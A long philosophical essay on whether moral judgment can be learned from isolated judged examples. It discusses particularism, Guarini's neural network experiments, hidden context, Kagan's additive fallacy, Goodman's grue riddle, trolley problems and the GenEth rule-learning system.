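Väyrynen sees little positive support for shapelessness. He separates the weak claim that no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel" from the strong claim that cruel acts share no descriptive pattern at all, even one that only moral inquiry could uncover. Wittgenstein's remarks may support the weak claim, but Väyrynen knows of no direct argument for the strong one. He also doubts that shapelessness has much to do with morality, because it may be just as hard to say what all painful things have in common without using the idea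 of pain. Students learn anatomy even though the body structures biologists classify may have no unity at the level of genes, since those structures can develop normally even after one of the genes involved is disabled.

### Prototypes and similarity

Another way to resist the third step is to appeal to psychology. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) accepts that he must explain how people acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can allow. According to Tsu, Dancy relies on the work of Eleanor Rosch, whose experimental subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins. To explain this, Rosch proposed that people learn a concept by picking up prototypical properties, which typical examples have and others may lack. A child might similarly learn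 "cruel" from a few typical cases, such as tormenting a cat, and judge other acts by their resemblance to those.

Tsu thinks that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have trouble explaining Rosch's result. If people recognise birds by a feature that all birds share, it is unclear why they should take longer to recognise penguins as birds.

Prototypes show that a learner can manage without a feature common to every case. But a computer that sorted acts by their resemblance to typical cruel acts would calculate a score for each act and compare it with a cut-off, so all the acts it called cruel would have in common a score above the cut-off. The dispute is then whether anyone can specify the resemblance in non-moral terms. Kicking a dog and forgetting to invite someone involve quite different movements, and they resemble each other only to someone who considers what the dog and the person left out suffer,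 and why.

Similarity also poses a problem for another argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They take it as a platitude that words apply to things because of what those things are like. That is why people ask defenders of abortion what makes infanticide different, and ask those who oppose contraception as unnatural why they don't oppose spectacles. If right acts had nothing in common, they argue, it would be incredible that we use the word "right" for them consistently.

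Tsu replies that people apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions. Whether the minerals count as similar depends on the measure of similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't said which measure they mean. Tsu dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern, just as "stealing or killing" would be a trivial account of wrongness.

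This is a weak objection to the argument from learning. "Jadeite or nephrite" covers all undiscovered jade, so a learner who had handled plenty of both could recognise new pieces. Tsu is right that this description does little to explain why people group the two together. But a learner only needs a pattern that extends to new cases, not the explanation a moral theorist is looking for.

Jay Garfield has a different worry, that people have limited minds, so any pattern they learn must be short and clear. If so, somebody should have stated it by now, and nobody has done so even for the concept of a game. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people may use a pattern they cannot put into words. Tsu says they still need to explain how anyone learns something so complex. Modern language models are at least an example of this happening, since they write grammatical English after training on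 text, although nobody has written down all the regularities they use.

### McKeever and Ridge on practical wisdom

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge offer another argument from moral competence in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They grant, for the sake of argument, that the same fact can count differently in different cases, but argue that competence still requires principles. In *A Matter of Principle* (2007), a review of their book and one by Dancy, Schroeder divides the argument into two stages.

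McKeever and Ridge's argument begins with the fact that people make justified moral judgments from short descriptions. Told that a man kicked a dog for fun, most people would condemn him without asking for more details. McKeever and Ridge think a short description could justify such a judgment only if there are true hedged principles, such as "other things equal, hurting animals for fun is wrong". If they are right, isolated examples are more promising than they look, because a learner could treat each one as evidence about what is normally right or wrong.

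Schroeder objects that people often draw justified conclusions from limited evidence without any such principle. Someone who has seen 100 swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white. It is far from clear that the justification requires a true principle that if 100 observed swans are white then, other things equal, all swans are. McKeever and Ridge would have to explain why moral judgment is different.

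The second stage is about practical wisdom, which they understand as the ability to gain moral knowledge in a wide range of situations, including completely new ones. They ask us to imagine Wanda, a wise person who visits an alien culture. Given all the non-moral facts, she should be able to judge what people do there. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, describes their explanation as a mental checklist. Wanda goes through every kind of fact that could be a reason and notes which are present. She then checks for anything that would enable, defeat, strengthen or weaken those reasons. Finally, she applies an exceptionless principle that determines how the remaining reasons balance out.

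Because nobody could check an endless list of possible reasons and defeaters, McKeever and Ridge infer that the list is finite and fairly short, and that a manageable set of exceptionless principles covers all of morality.

Schroeder points out that McKeever and Ridge reject the same inference about evidence. They accept that almost anything can be evidence for almost anything else, and that almost anything can defeat that evidence. A muddy boot might be evidence of a burglary, unless the householder is a gardener. People still gain plenty of knowledge without a short list of everything that could count as evidence. Schroeder also doubts that anyone could judge correctly in every new situation, and one can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anyone could.

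Leibowitz has several further objections:

- Ordinary people have some moral knowledge without a complete checklist. Perhaps wise people do the same thing as everyone else and are just better at it.
- People can tell that an act is dangerous without knowing in advance every feature that could make an act dangerous.
- A checklist is no use unless one knows when to consult it. If that requires another checklist, there is no end to them.
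- Whether wise people in fact reason this way is an empirical matter, and reflecting on the idea of wisdom can't settle it.

Leibowitz suggests that wisdom is more like the skill of an off-road motorcyclist. She learned on certain kinds of ground, copes well with slightly different ground, and probably learns faster than a novice on completely new ground. He imagines Wendy, who is as reliable as Wanda in familiar and similar settings but cannot form moral judgments in a radically unfamiliar one. It would be odd to deny that Wendy is wise.

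These objections seriously weaken the second stage. If wisdom can be as limited as Wendy's, it doesn't require a complete list of reasons and defeaters. A developer might be happy with an AI system that had her abilities, but would have to worry about what it did in unfamiliar cases. Wendy forms no judgment about those cases, whereas an ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, produces a verdict on any input.

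### Principles that allow for exceptions

Several philosophers think that real moral principles exist but work differently from the exceptionless laws in McKeever and Ridge's account. On these views, a learner can pick up something general that still allows for new circumstances.

Richard Holton proposes that moral principles contain a tacit clause, "and that's it". For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. The clause means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts at hand. When a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, a different principle might apply: if an act is a lie that saves an innocent person's life, and that's it, then the act is right. This case doesn't refute the first principle, because the lie also saves a life and so the first principle's clause isn't met. Holton thinks that each moral truth can be explained by a principle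 of this kind, but that no finite set of principles explains every moral truth, since there may always be a further fact that calls for a new principle.

His clause shows what goes wrong with an isolated example. Suppose a man opens his flatmate's letters because the flatmate has asked him to, and someone records "A man opens his flatmate's letters: permissible". The record is accurate but leaves out the request. A learner that assumes the record is complete will conclude that opening other people's letters is permissible when no other facts are relevant.

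Väyrynen's hedged principles, whose exceptions come from the same explanation as the rule, can hold even if morality is shapeless. There might be separate hedged principles, such as that kicking animals is cruel and that mocking sensitive people is cruel, with no descriptive similarity between the acts they cover. He also thinks such principles are enough to explain practical wisdom, so a wise person doesn't need exceptionless ones.

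Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat "lying is wrong" as a defeasible generalisation, meaning one that holds in privileged or normal conditions. Their view covers the lie to the murderer, but it also covers bluffing in a game where deception is part of the fun. Bluffing is acceptable there because the principle against lying has no point in such a game, not because a more important principle overrides it.

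The privileged conditions are hard to identify because they needn't be the most common ones. If someone collected examples of lying entirely from poker games, nearly all the lies would be innocent, and a learner that went by frequency would wrongly conclude that lying is acceptable by default. Ravi Thakral, who thinks that moral principles are generics, compares "mosquitoes have wings" with "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". People accept both sentences, although most mosquitoes don't carry the virus. Thakral suggests that "pleasure is good" may have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong", just as the sentence about wings has fewer exceptions than the one about the virus.

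A principle can have exceptions without being vague. The logician John Horty has developed a formal theory of defaults, which are rules that hold unless something defeats them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can infer that Tweety flies, but should withdraw the inference if they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Schroeder notes that Horty's theory also covers enablers, defeaters and facts that strengthen or weaken a reason, and that it uses general principles to explain how they all work. Tsu uses Horty's work against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because it explains competence with the word "bird" without appealing to a feature that all birds share. The theory is at least as awkward for particularists, because it accounts for exceptions with a formal logic.

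### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections by following mathematical rules, which are not moral rules. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested Dancy's suggestion by building small networks to classify moral cases.

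In each case, Jack or Jill either killed the other or allowed the other to die. Guarini used six motives and eight consequences, including self-defence, revenge, the suffering of many innocent people and freedom from an imposed burden. The network received each case one phrase at a time. It had eight input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, and another 24 units that stored a copy of the hidden units' values, so that earlier phrases could affect how it processed later ones. The single output unit was supposed to reach 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

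Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. In one training method, the target output was 0 until the network had received the whole case. In the other, he trained it to classify the case as it came in. The second method was always faster and sometimes worked where the first failed completely, probably because verdicts on parts of a case help to show what each new fact contributes. The judge in the promise case changed her verdict twice as she learned more, and her notebook would provide this kind of information if it recorded all the facts she knew at each step.

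Some of the cases came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known argument about abortion. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar in the ways that matter. Others reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to treat allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape one as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, the network classified all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind, in line with its training.

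The network also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although Guarini had never directly trained it on cases this simple. When he replaced the act with a meaningless placeholder and kept the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that, in this network, killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour. On his reading, the network had implicitly learned contributory standards, much like Ross's duties.

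Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose killing counts −3, allowing someone to die −1 and freedom from a burden +2, and an act is permissible if its total is above zero. Killing for freedom then scores −1, allowing a death for freedom +1, killing alone −3 and freedom alone +2. The resulting verdicts match the network's in all four cases.

The same verdicts also fit a more holistic account, in which freedom from a burden counts for nothing when someone is killed. Killing for freedom would then score −3 and still be impermissible. To decide between such accounts, Guarini looked inside the network. Its 24 hidden units give each case 24 numbers, which can be treated as the case's position in a 24-dimensional space. The permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides along the direction in which the cases varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents tended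 to move a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and freedom from a burden tended to move it towards the permissible side.

One case of killing for freedom was closer to the permissible cases as a group than to the impermissible ones, even though the network ultimately classified it as impermissible. Guarini takes this as evidence that freedom still counted in favour of the act and that killing outweighed it only at the last step. He measured closeness with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a group is in each direction, and he accepts that other measures might give different results. The evidence for his reading is therefore suggestive, but it goes well beyond what the verdicts alone could show.

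Guarini also argues that extreme holism can't explain learning. If features had no tendency to count for or against an act outside the cases they appeared in, a learner would have nothing to carry over to a new case and would be no better than a lookup table. This is convincing, but Dancy's view is less extreme. He allows that a feature can count one way by default, though other facts may cancel or reverse this.

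Guarini argues against Dancy's view by describing a group of people in a cave where a large man blocks the only exit. In one version they must kill him to get out, in another they must wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort to move. Killing him seems morally more like wounding him than like asking him to move. Guarini thinks this is because the killing still counts against the act, even if saving everyone outweighs it. If saving the group cancelled the reason against killing, the difference would be hard to explain. This is a good reason to think that killing still counts against the act in the cave, though Dancy could accept this and say that in other cases it doesn't.

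The experiments are much weaker evidence about morality than about learning. Guarini chose both the features and the training verdicts. If he mostly judged cases by weighing a few considerations against each other, the network would tend to find that structure in his verdicts. The network also couldn't find relevant features itself. Guarini points out that rape and enslavement both violate a person's autonomy, but that "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no listed feature. A network of this kind would miss the connection unless someone added autonomy to the descriptions and trained it further.

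### A pattern that nobody can state

Suppose that a much larger network learned from finitely many cases and then gave the right verdict on almost any new case, using only non-moral descriptions. Strong shapelessness would then be very hard to defend, because the network would be a finite procedure for sorting right acts from wrong ones by their descriptive features, which is what McDowell said might not exist. As Väyrynen points out, shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so even a pattern too complex for human language or thought would be a shape.

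Today's language models are not quite such a test, even if they are as good at moral reasoning as Lazar thinks. They learned from text full of words like "cruel", "betrayed" and "deserved", written by people who share a form of life. McDowell could say that a model succeeds because it has picked up these people's moral concepts, and that non-moral descriptions alone would never have been enough.

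A successful network might also give us no principle that anyone could use. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard surveyable if it is short enough for people to reason with consciously, and notes that a machine could use a much longer one. The operating system Debian 4.0 had over 200 million lines of code, which he estimates would fill about 1,000 printed volumes. A computer can run it, but nobody could read a moral principle that long and decide whether to agree with it. The network may also be unable to give its reasons. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes his own network as having implicit reasons that it cannot represent or offer to anyone.

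Guarini suggests that both sides may be partly right. Perhaps nobody could master moral judgment unless features such as killing usually counted the same way, as generalists would expect, but there are too many exceptions to list, as particularists would expect. He doesn't claim to have shown this, but if it's true, a developer could train a reliable moral judge and still have no principles to publish beyond rough generalisations with unstated exceptions.

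If a network failed to learn a moral principle from examples, this wouldn't show that there was no principle to find. "Return what you borrow if it was the lender's to lend" is a short principle, but nobody could learn it from records that never mention who owned the borrowed items.

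## Three ways an isolated example can mislead a learner

Examples can mislead a learner even if every verdict in them is correct. The description may omit a fact that the verdict depends on (hidden context). A fact in the description may count in favour of an act in one setting and against it in another (interaction). Many different rules may fit all the examples (underdetermination). These problems need different remedies, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

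### Hidden context

Suppose that returning a borrowed item is right only if the lender is of sound mind and didn't steal it. The mad friend with the weapons fails the first condition, and the lender of the stolen library book fails the second. Suppose also that in a set of records, 98% of lenders are of sound mind, 97% didn't steal what they lent, and the two conditions are independent. For each record, the learner sees only the words "returned it" and a verdict of right or wrong.

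Returning the item was right in 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.06% of these cases. Because the descriptions are identical, the learner has to give the same answer every time, and the best answer is "right". It has learned the rule "always return what you borrow", which is wrong in about 4.9% of cases.

Suppose someone uses the same learner in a hospital ward where only half the lenders are of sound mind. Returning the item is right in 0.5 × 0.97 = 48.5% of cases there, so the rule is wrong in 51.5%. The same conditions make returning something right in both places, but the mix of circumstances is different.

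To put this generally, let x be the recorded description and c a possible context. Let P(c | x) be the share of training cases with description x that have context c, and let r(x, c) be 1 if the act is right in that context and 0 if it is wrong. The share of training cases in which the act is right is a sum over contexts:

p(x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · r(x, c)

If p(x) is above one half, the learner will answer "right". In a new place, where the contexts have different shares Q(c | x), that answer has an error rate of:

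error = Σ_c Q(c | x) · [1 − r(x, c)]

Returning the borrowed item is wrong in three contexts, which together make up 4.94% of cases in the training records: the lender is a thief of sound mind (2.94%), an honest person of unsound mind (1.94%), or a thief of unsound mind (0.06%).

More records of the same kind won't help the learner work out which context it is in now. A million of them would let it estimate p(x) very precisely, but p(x) depends on how common each context was in the training data.

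Hidden context is also easy to mistake for human error. A developer who looked through these records would find thousands of identical descriptions, about 5% of them with the opposite verdict to the rest. The developer might naturally assume those verdicts were mistakes and delete them, which would remove the only evidence that the descriptions left something out.

The remedy is a fuller description, but the training data can be a poor guide to which facts to add. Adding only information about theft to the records would reduce the learner's error rate on the original mix of cases from 4.9% to 1.9%, while adding only the lender's state of mind would reduce it to 2.9%. A developer who could record only one more fact would therefore choose theft. In the hospital ward, however, the learner given information about theft would still be wrong 48.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the learner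 given the lender's state of mind.

### Interaction

A learner with a complete description can still go wrong if it assumes that each fact always counts the same way. For example, the fact that an action would wake a sleeping man normally counts against it, but counts in favor of it if his house is on fire.

Suppose a learner scores each option by adding up fixed weights, and calls it right if the total is above zero and wrong if it is below. Let b be the starting score, w the weight of waking the man and f the weight of the fire. To get all four verdicts right, the learner needs:

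- Waking him in a fire is right: b + w + f > 0
- Letting him sleep in a fire is wrong: b + f < 0
- Waking him when there is no fire is wrong: b + w < 0
- Letting him sleep when there is no fire is right: b > 0

Adding the inequalities for the two right acts gives 2b + w + f > 0, but adding those for the two wrong acts gives 2b + w + f < 0, so no fixed weights fit all four cases.

The weights b = 1, w = −2 and f = −2 give the right answer in three of the four cases, but they classify waking the man in a fire as wrong. Fires are rare, so a learner with these weights would do very well on a typical set of cases.

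An extra weight of +4 for waking someone in a fire would correct the mistake. An atomist might say that this weight stands for the real reason to wake him, which is that it saves his life, and that saving a life always counts in favour of an act. That may well be true, but someone still has to notice that waking and fire matter in combination. A neural network with a few hidden units can represent the combination without anyone pointing it out, if its training examples reveal it. If people recorded only good conduct, the examples would include waking people in fires and letting them sleep otherwise, all labelled "right", so a learner could fit them by approving of everything.

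### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In a pair by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to inherit a fortune. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but as he enters the bathroom, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown. Smith killed and Jones only let someone die, yet Jones seems just as bad. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. If so, when it is permissible for doctors to let a patient die, they can't object to euthanasia merely because it is killing.

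Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) attacked this style of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan argued that it assumes a morally relevant feature must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. He thought this in turn assumed that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features, so that changing one contribution would always change the total. Kagan questioned why the features should add up, since they might multiply or combine in some other way.

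Suppose that an act is exactly as bad as its worst feature. Let killing have a badness of 5, letting die a badness of 2, and wanting a child dead for his money a badness of 10. Smith and Jones both score 10 because of their motive, so comparing them shows no difference between killing and letting die. If their motives were decent, they would score 5 and 2.

Other matched pairs seem to give the opposite result from Rachels's. In one from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, you are a mountain rescue worker driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for treatment that will save their lives. A boulder is rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If you stop to free him, Alastair and Bryan will die, so you drive on. In the other version, the boulder blocks the road, and you can reach the hospital only by pushing it towards Charlie. Charlie dies and two people live in both versions,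 but driving past him seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not.

Philosophers disagree about what this clash shows. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, holds that at least one of the conflicting intuitions about killing and letting die must be mistaken, so each side needs to explain how the other went wrong. On Kagan's view, both verdicts could be correct, because a feature can matter in the mountain case and make no difference in the bathroom case. The mistake would be to generalise from either pair. Kagan's diagnosis seems to fit the verdicts themselves better, since Smith can be as bad as Jones even if you may not push the boulder. Hill's point holds only if the intuitions are about killing and letting die in general.

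Rachels's pair also may not test the right thing. As *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* explains, Warren Quinn pointed out that, on the traditional view, killing is harder to justify than letting die. This doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified failure to save someone, and neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. Richard Trammell added that two wines may differ even if you can't taste the difference after mixing both with green persimmon juice. The two men's willingness to see a child die for money could likewise mask a subtler difference between killing and letting die.

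Matched pairs are still useful. If two cases differ in only one feature and deserve different verdicts, that feature matters in that setting. But a learner can't infer that the feature matters elsewhere, and if the verdicts are the same, it can't infer that the feature never matters. Contrasting cases therefore address interaction only if they cover several settings. A learner that saw only the two cases with the fire might wake people when there is no fire, so it also needs the two cases without one.

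Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that Kagan's criticism applies only to a naive kind of addition. He uses a view that he credits to Kant, that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Write v for value, G for "she is virtuous" and H for "she is happy". The view is then:

v(G and H) > v(G and not-H), but v(not-G and not-H) > v(not-G and H)

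Under naive addition, v(G and H) = v(G) + v(H), so the first inequality requires happiness to be worth more than unhappiness, and the second requires the reverse. Brown notes that naive addition is absurd anyway. "She is happy and she is happy" means the same as "she is happy", so the value of "she is happy" would have to equal twice itself, which means it is zero. The same reasoning applies to every statement, so nothing would have any value.

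Brown attributes the absurdity to double-counting. In his corrected version, the value of "virtuous and happy" is the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "happy if virtuous". "Happy if virtuous" can have a different value from "happy if vicious", so addition becomes compatible with Kant's view. Brown concludes that proper additivity places almost no limits on how good complete situations can be.

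This is a good defence of additivity, but it makes additivity nearly useless to a learner. Fixed weights were appealing because a learner could work out the weight of happiness from a few cases and use it in all the others. If happiness can have a separate value for each kind of person, a learner can't work out its value for vicious people from its value for virtuous people.

### Underdetermination

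Suppose that a learner has complete descriptions and can represent any combination of features. It may still not know which rule to adopt. Imagine that the description of a borrowed item covers five yes-or-no features:

- The lender is of unsound mind.
- The lender stole the item.
- The lender has told the borrower to keep it.
- The borrower needs it to save a life.
- It is a Tuesday.

Five yes-or-no features allow for 2⁵ = 32 situations. A rule labels each situation "right" or "wrong", so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If the learner is given the correct verdicts for 20 situations, 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit those examples. For each of the other 12 situations, half of these remaining rules say "right" and half say "wrong". Without some further assumption, the 20 examples therefore provide no evidence about the other 12.

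Now suppose the learner knows that the rule has the form "returning the item is right unless a defeater is present". It only has to find out which of the five features are defeaters, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible rules. Five cases, each with exactly one of the features present, are enough to identify the rule. For example, if returning the item is wrong when the lender stole it and nothing else is unusual, theft is a defeater. If returning it on an ordinary Tuesday is right, Tuesday isn't one. The learner can then work out the verdicts on the other 27 situations.

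Badly chosen cases are much less informative. If theft is a defeater and the learner sees all 16 situations in which the lender stole the item, every verdict will be "wrong". The learner can work out that theft is a defeater but learns nothing about the other four features.

In this example, the assumption about the rule's form eliminates almost all the possible rules, cutting 4.3 billion to 32 before the learner has seen any cases. If the assumption is false, the learner will be confidently wrong. For instance, the lender may have stolen the book from a library and then told the borrower to keep it. Perhaps it is right for the borrower to give it back so that the lender can return it to the library and apologise, even though giving it back would be wrong if only one of those two features were present. The learner could not discover this from the five single-feature cases.

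A person who gives verdicts can also help the learner rule out more candidate rules by stating reasons. Suppose all five features are present and the person says only that returning the item would be wrong. This eliminates only one of the 32 rules, the one that lists no defeaters. If the person adds "because the lender stole it", the learner knows that theft is on the list, which eliminates the 16 rules that omit it. This works only if the stated reason is the real one and the learner understands how far it applies. Experiments that train AI models with stated reasons test whether the models benefit in practice.

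Underdetermination also affects a learner that tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour, since many goals could lead to the same behaviour.

### Goodman's riddle

In an open-ended world, no set of examples eliminates every rival rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with what he called the new riddle of induction. He defined the word "grue" using an arbitrary future date, such as the start of 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald that miners first dig up in 2031.

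An obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. The word "bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and covers blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

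Digging up a green emerald in 2031 would refute this version of the grue rule, but not a version with the date 2040. Goodman's own solution appealed to past practice. People have often used "green" to make predictions that came true, so the word has become entrenched, and "grue" hasn't. This describes well how people choose between the two rules, but it may not give them a reason to think they are choosing correctly.

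The riddle also arises for moral rules stated in ordinary words. Suppose a human keeps the secret in every example. "People should keep secrets" and "people and AI systems should keep secrets" fit those examples equally well, but they differ on whether AI systems should keep secrets, which is the case an AI developer cares about most. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the categories entrenched among people probably influence its guesses too. That makes strange rules like the one about emeralds unlikely, but it helps less when two rules both use ordinary words.

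### Telling the faults apart

If two cases have the same description but different verdicts, no rule that uses only the description can produce both verdicts. Either the description leaves something out or someone made a mistake. Contrasting cases and assumptions about the form of the rule can't show which, so the learner may have to ask the people who gave the verdicts.

When the effect of one feature depends on another, identical cases don't conflict, but a learner that gives each feature a fixed weight can't fit the training examples however long it trains. Underdetermination, where more than one principle fits the examples, can't be detected from the training examples alone. A developer can detect it by training several learners that all fit the examples and checking whether they disagree about new cases. This can fail if all the learners share the same bias, as they would if they started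 from the same language model.

Fuller descriptions reduce hidden context, but they make underdetermination worse. If a developer adds a sixth yes-or-no feature to the description of the borrowed item, there are 64 possible situations. The same 20 verdicts leave 44 open, so the number of rules that fit rises from 4,096 to about 17.6 trillion. But if the rule is known to have the form "right unless a listed defeater is present", the extra feature requires only one more well-chosen case. A developer who wants to record more context therefore needs either many more examples or better assumptions about how context matters.

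### Stripped-down cases in psychology

Two real cases rarely differ in exactly one respect, so people who want contrasting cases usually invent them. Invented cases tend to be short and odd, and some moral psychologists think their field has relied on them too much.

The most popular examples are trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man off a bridge into its path. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 behavioural science publications since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported original studies using them.

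Bauman and colleagues doubt that the results reveal much about everyday moral judgment. They argue that people don't take the problems seriously, that the events are unlike anything most people will face, and that the problems may not engage the mental processes people use in real moral situations. When they surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge version and 33% at the switch version. The students still judged pushing the man more wrong than flipping the switch.

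The laughter is suggestive but indirect evidence, because someone can laugh at a ridiculous story and still judge it as they would judge a real event. Bauman and colleagues rely on other research to link laughter to judgment. That research suggests that people treat humorous situations as removed from real concerns. Bauman and colleagues think psychologists should keep using such dilemmas, but recognise their limits and use other kinds of cases as well.

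*The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments* criticizes "decontextualized, impoverished stimuli" more broadly. In ordinary life, people making a moral judgment know who did what, where and when, can often infer why, and may have a relationship with those involved. The article suggests that studies which include such facts might better predict how people behave.

A stripped-down case isn't necessarily an isolated example, because its description may include everything that matters. The footbridge problem, for instance, may specify that the man's body will stop the trolley. But a reader who doesn't believe this may instead judge whether to push someone to his death on the slim chance that it will help. If a developer then trains a model on the original description with this reader's verdict, the reader's doubt becomes hidden context, because it affected the verdict but isn't in the training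 example.

Short cases are also useful because a researcher can change one detail and keep the rest fixed. A learner needs such comparisons to detect interactions between details. A rich account of a real event might differ from any other in hundreds of details, and nobody could tell which of them had changed the verdict.

### What imaginary cases can teach a particularist

Particularists have a deeper reason to distrust imaginary cases. If a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, a verdict on an imaginary act might have no bearing on a real one. Yet people often argue from imaginary cases, and Dancy accepts that a particularist has to make sense of this.

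His example concerns the Elgin Marbles, ancient Greek sculptures in Britain that Greece wants back. He compares this to a case in which an unscrupulous trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too little and keeps the money. When the orphan grows up and asks for the property, the collector seems to have some moral obligation to return it. So, the argument goes, Britain ought to return the marbles.

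A generalist would try to extract a principle from the orphan's case and apply it to the marbles. Dancy calls this hopeless in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, and Nate Jackson (2016) gives two of his reasons in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*. First, an imaginary case leaves many details unspecified, and the real case may contain something that stops the important features from counting. Second, to be sure that the verdict applies to the real case, one would have to know that the real case has the same morally relevant features and no others. Anyone who knew that would already understand the real case and wouldn't need the imaginary one.

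The point about unspecified details is strong, and is another example of hidden context. The claim that imaginary cases would be unnecessary is less convincing. Someone might know all the facts about the marbles and still be unsure what to conclude, perhaps because of loyalty to Britain or Greece. It could help to judge a case about strangers with the same pattern of facts.

Dancy proposes that an imaginary case reminds people how a feature can matter, and that someone with many such reminders has a checklist of things to look for. This checklist is much less ambitious than McKeever and Ridge's, since it only helps people avoid overlooking something. On Dancy's view, the story of the stolen library book teaches a learner to ask who owns a borrowed item, but doesn't determine what to do with the answer. Asking still helps, because it makes the learner less likely to be misled by hidden context.

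Others have used particularist ideas to sort good imaginary cases from bad ones. As Jackson reports, Jakob Elster thinks that outlandish cases can play only a limited role in moral argument, because they don't have the same mix of relevant features as the cases people actually face. Joseph Spino replies that an impossible case is a problem only if the impossibility signals a morally relevant difference. But he also warns that if an imaginary case is much easier to judge than the real one, that may be a sign that they differ in some way that matters.

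Particularists also have to explain how anyone learns to notice what matters. Brad Hooker doubts that they can, and Dancy says little except that good judges have had a successful moral education. In *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, Nate Jackson uses the American philosopher John Dewey's account of habit to explain this learning. Jackson describes children at his church who worked out what poor families needed, chose livestock that would help, and raised the money to buy it. In activities like this, other people challenge how a child describes the situation as well as what the child does. A learner that receives only finished descriptions and verdicts doesn't get this kind of correction.

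Jackson thinks reminders can't explain everything people learn from cases. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and sends her husband Uriah to the front line to die. The prophet Nathan then tells David about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David angrily demands that the rich man be punished, and Nathan replies, "You are the man!" David already knew how powerful he was and how vulnerable Uriah was, so the story didn't remind him of a feature he had missed. Jackson concludes that a case can change how someone sees a whole situation, for instance by getting them to take another person's point of view.

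Nathan's story worked partly because he didn't begin by saying that the rich man was David, who might then have given a different verdict. Leaving out a fact can improve a verdict if the fact would bias the judge, but it can ruin one if the fact is morally relevant. The identity of the person who acted can be either kind of fact. A king's guilt shouldn't depend on whether he is the one judging it, but whether a man may open a child's letters could well depend on whether he is the child's father.

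## Learning from judged cases

Guarini's small networks learned from judged cases, but any rules they followed were hidden in the strengths of their connections. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted rules that people could read and that a machine could cite to justify its actions. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives such rules from cases on which ethicists agree.

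### Deriving a rule step by step

GenEth compares two actions at a time. An ethicist names the morally relevant features of a case and scores both actions on each feature. A positive score means the action satisfies a duty, and a negative score means it violates one. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In their first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The scores below are for preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order:

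- Taking control: (1, −1, −1)
- Leaving the driver in control: (1, −1, 1)

The ethicist thinks the car should leave the driver in control, so the difference is (0, 0, 2). In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The scores are (1, 1, −1) for taking control and (1, −1, 1) for leaving the driver in control. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the difference is (0, 2, −2).

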